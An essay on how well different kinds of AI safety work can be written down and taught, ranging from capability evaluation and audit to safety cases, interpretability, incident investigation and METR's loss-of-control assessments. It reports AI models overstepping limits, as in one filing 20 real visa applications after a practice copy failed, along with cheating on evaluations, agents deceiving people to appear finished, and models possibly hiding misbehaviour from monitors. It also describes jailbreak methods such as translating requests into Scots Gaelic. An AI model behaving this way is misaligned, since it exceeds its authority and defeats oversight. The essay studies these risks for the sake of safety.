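As with GPT-5.4, METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating. METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected runs gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on the longest tasks. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities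 were not far beyond those of other leading models. A better scanner would have found the cheating more reliably, but METR would still have had to decide how to count it.

The table sets out the work that remains with people at each stage, and who could plausibly do it.

| Stage | Work left to people | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Choosing the obstacle to test and checking the answers | Specialists in the threat |
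| Building environments | Deciding what an agent can reach and testing the containment | Security engineers |
| Tuning prompts | Making sure the score is trustworthy and deciding when to stop | Trained newcomers on familiar tests, experienced evaluators on new ones |
| Running tests | Responding when an agent does something unexpected | Trained operators with security staff on call |
| Scoring | Marking a new sample for each model and task | Trained newcomers for refusals, subject experts for biology |
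| Reading transcripts | Checking flagged cases and noticing new problems | Trained newcomers for known patterns, experienced evaluators for new ones |
| Writing up | Deciding what the evidence supports | Experienced evaluators with subject experts |

Most of this work requires specialists from several fields, and much of it belongs to biologists and security engineers rather than evaluators. Evaluators mainly contribute the ability to notice when a result looks wrong. For example, the guide's refusal scanner exists because researchers thought the Cybench scores were too low and investigated.

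The jobs newcomers could do are also the ones AI is taking over fastest, so automation could disrupt the training of new specialists, just as outsourcing routine work could. Marking samples by hand could replace some of that training. Somebody has to do it for every new model anyway, and a junior evaluator who marks 200 outputs beside an expert would see both the model's mistakes and the judge's.

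## Whether other AI safety knowledge is harder to codify

A junior evaluator who marks answers beside an expert can also study software, checklists and marking schemes. Newcomers to other parts of AI safety may have a professional exam to study for, or almost nothing. The table rates each area on the four tests of codification. Its last column shows whether the work measures the danger or, for security and training, whether it reduces the danger. A question mark indicates a rating based on little evidence.

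| Area | Written down | Teams agree | Newcomers can learn it | Fits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Largely | Partly | Partly? | Partly |
| Information security | Largely | Partly | Largely | Partly |
| Internal audit | Largely | Partly? | Largely | Partly? |
| Safeguard testing | Partly | Partly? | Partly? | Partly |
| Safety cases | Partly | Partly? | Little? | Partly? |
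| Alignment training | Partly | Unknown | Partly? | Little? |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly? | Partly? | Little |
| Incident investigation | Partly | Unknown | Little? | Largely? |

Evaluation gets its ratings for four reasons. It has detailed guidance for question sets. Different teams agree on some results but not others. Free courses are available, but nobody has compared them with an apprenticeship. Scores on written tests are only loosely related to success in the laboratory.

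### Security and internal audit

Protecting models from theft, if it counts as AI safety, is more codified than dangerous-capability evaluation. ISO 27001, an international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage information security, and accredited auditors certify organisations that comply. Under SOC 2, a framework from the American accounting profession, an auditor reports on a company's controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already publicise credentials of this kind.

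Newcomers to security can study for recognised exams. Gomez and colleagues think traditional security-audit skills transfer well to AI companies. Someone who has checked a bank's access controls could check who can log in to an unreleased model, even if they know little about how the model works.

Assessors agree more consistently on some security questions than on others. Two auditors should get the same answer to a simple factual question about who has access, but security professionals often give the same software flaw different severity scores, even when they use the standard scoring system.

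A certificate is also weak evidence that a company could stop the most capable thieves. In 2024 RAND described five levels of security for AI models, each meant to stop a stronger attacker, and thought the highest would take years to reach. A company could hold an ordinary certificate and still be far below that level. Evaluators are targets too. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

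Internal auditors check how a company governs itself and manages risk, and they report to its board. The profession dates from the 1930s and has its own standards and qualifications. Gomez and colleagues describe how internal auditors at an AI company could check whether the people entitled to block a release had seen the test results, or whether misuse of a model would show up in the company's logs. Established audit methods cover both tasks well. Auditors might also have to judge whether a dangerous-capability evaluation reflects what the model can do, which would require AI safety specialists, who are scarce. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent head of audit could bring in these specialists from outside.

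The ratings for internal audit come mainly from its record in other industries. Two auditors would probably agree on whether a safety committee had met, but less often on whether its oversight was good. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was yet checking AI developers' governance as a whole. Yearly audits might also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits.

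### What evaluation borrowed

Those who call evaluation the most codifiable part of AI safety can reply that other professions codified security and audit long before large language models existed. On that view, evaluation is the most codified knowledge that AI safety itself has produced.

But evaluators also borrowed a lot. They took confidence intervals from statistics, random assignment from medical trials, and hacking puzzles from security contests. They had to work out for themselves how to draw out a model's abilities and what to do when it recognises a test, and these are among the least codified parts of the job. Evaluation is therefore more codified than interpretability or alignment training partly because it borrowed, which is the same objection the reply makes about security.

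The reply still holds in a weaker form. An internal auditor can bring a nearly complete method to an AI company, but neither statisticians nor doctors had a procedure for testing whether a chatbot could help a novice make a weapon. People working on AI safety had to assemble one, and they wrote Inspect and the STREAM checklist for that purpose.

Work against AI-generated child abuse images is another candidate for the most codifiable part of AI safety knowledge. The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the science in that area as comparatively mature and identifies standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Dangerous-capability evaluation has nearly the opposite problem, since its guidance is ahead of the evidence that its tests track real harm.

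### Testing safeguards

Safeguard testers do work very similar to that of capability evaluators but have less guidance. The international network's July document doesn't cover safeguard testing, and the best written procedure is probably a set of principles that AISI published in 2025. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans how to keep checking, and decides whether the evidence is good enough, but the tester still has to think of the attacks.

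Teams can disagree about whether an attack worked. In 2023, researchers reported that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. When another team tried it, the answers looked alarming at first but turned out to be too vague to be much use. A better scoring method can settle such disagreements, but there is little evidence on whether two expert teams would find the same weaknesses in a new safeguard.

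Newcomers can learn to break a model's safeguards by entering public competitions, such as those Gray Swan runs, where they quickly find out whether an attempt counts. Nobody seems to have measured how skilled they become this way.

The testers attack the real safeguards, whereas a virology quiz is only a proxy for the danger. But Gomez and colleagues point out that the results lose their value as attackers invent new methods, and a low success rate can mislead. Gray Swan estimated a 5.7% success rate per attempt for chemical misuse of Gemini 4 Neon. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

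### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms for decades, and AI safety has borrowed this format too. An AI developer might start with the claim that its model won't cause a catastrophe, break this into smaller claims, and support one of them with a test showing that the model can't do something an attacker would need it to do. Any weakness in the test then weakens the safety case, and the argument no longer holds once a model has the ability.

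Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, and METR has reviewed several. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR now has a written method for such reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses each major claim along three dimensions, starting with whether Anthropic supplied adequate information.

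METR and Anthropic have still disagreed despite using a written method. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly in a report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about the same model automating research did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. They then disagreed about the early-warning threshold in the August report.

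A reviewer can reject an argument and still believe its conclusion, so these verdicts don't show how often METR and Anthropic disagree about danger. Comparing safety cases that two teams wrote independently for the same model, using the same evidence, would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Newcomers can read METR's reviews as worked examples, but few people have seen the private evidence behind them, so it is hard to learn how the reviewers weighed it.

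### Training a model and looking inside it

Alignment training is meant to give a model good aims and habits, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A competent programmer can do this to a small model with open software and published recipes, and ARENA's free course has exercises on it. The methods that leading companies use are harder to learn. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies study their competitors' published reports to see how those companies handle alignment training, but that the reports generally lack the practical detail the researchers need. Some of what outsiders lack is secret rather than tacit, as it was for Collins's laser builders.

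Cotra, who works with METR, also points out that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or just taught it to game the alignment benchmarks. Two companies could follow the same recipe and get the same scores without learning whether either model would behave well when nobody was checking. There seems to be no published comparison of independent teams applying the same training to the same frontier model, so it is unknown whether their results would agree.

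Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, is about as easy to start learning as evaluation. *Evaluation Techniques*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, introduces both behavioural methods for examining what a model does and internal methods for examining how it does it. ARENA teaches some of the internal methods with open software.

Evidence on whether teams agree is limited. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough. Interpretability tools can also be unstable. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that a person can label, but two autoencoders trained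 on the same model from different random starting points can find substantially different features.

No one has an accepted way to estimate how much harm a model could do from a feature inside it. A model's score on a virology test is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can at least compare it with an expert's score.

### Investigating incidents

Unlike evaluators, incident investigators don't have to show that a test resembles the danger, because something has already gone wrong in the real world. However, their written methods are much newer than evaluators'.

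*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the US government started writing guidance on AI incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had been practising on a copy of a government form when the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after that appointment, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

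In its July 2026 framework, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, The Decoder reports. They would need to run the models involved, read full transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, so another team couldn't repeat the work exactly.

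Few people have had the chance to learn how to investigate AI incidents or to check each other's conclusions. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face break-in met the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A bill in Congress would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). In aviation, new crash investigators learn alongside experienced colleagues and can study decades of published reports, which suggests how a permanent board could help newcomers learn to investigate AI incidents.

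### METR's proposal for assessing loss of control

METR's 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, draws on several of these areas. It concerns the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them. METR wants developers to work with it to produce and publish evidence about how they use AI internally, including evidence on alignment and the pace of AI research.

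For alignment, METR would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. Suppose a model misbehaves 50 times in a million runs and staff catch 40 of the cases (80%). The developer then trains the model not to misbehave, and staff catch only four. The model may now misbehave five times, with staff still catching 80%, or it may still misbehave 50 times but hide it so well that staff catch only 8%. Staff catch four cases either way, so an investigator has to look at what the training rewarded.

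METR already has part of a written scheme for classifying misaligned behaviour. Its June progress report charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it tried to conceal this. Agents given hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which are the easiest evidence on alignment to standardise.

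The other question is how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR tried assessing this at Anthropic between August and October, and found that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company can also speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people, so an assessor has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of that spending. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

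Capability tests still have a place in this kind of assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used them. To judge agents' capabilities, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, the companies' own accounts and public reports. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. A contractor could have run the benchmarks, but combining the results with the other evidence was much harder to delegate, and METR had no established template for the exercise.

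Moving in this direction would make standard tests a smaller part of the evidence behind a decision, but there are good reasons to do it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and no question set can measure those.

Cotra thinks third-party investigations of this kind should resemble science more than auditing, because companies don't yet make claims standardized enough to audit. Investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence however they could, and publish as much of it as possible. She thinks this could lead to shared standards, because outside scientists could check the investigators' judgement and companies could copy methods that worked elsewhere.

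The terms have so far varied between assessments. The companies in the pilot could not veto the joint report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, was based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR saw far more for the study of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

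Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules that bind auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Evaluators could adopt conflict-of-interest rules from accountancy fairly quickly, without waiting for a settled method of measuring loss-of-control risk. Redaction is harder to deal with. Anthropic said it removed evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster, but the details that would help them may be the same ones an outside scientist needs to check METR's conclusions.
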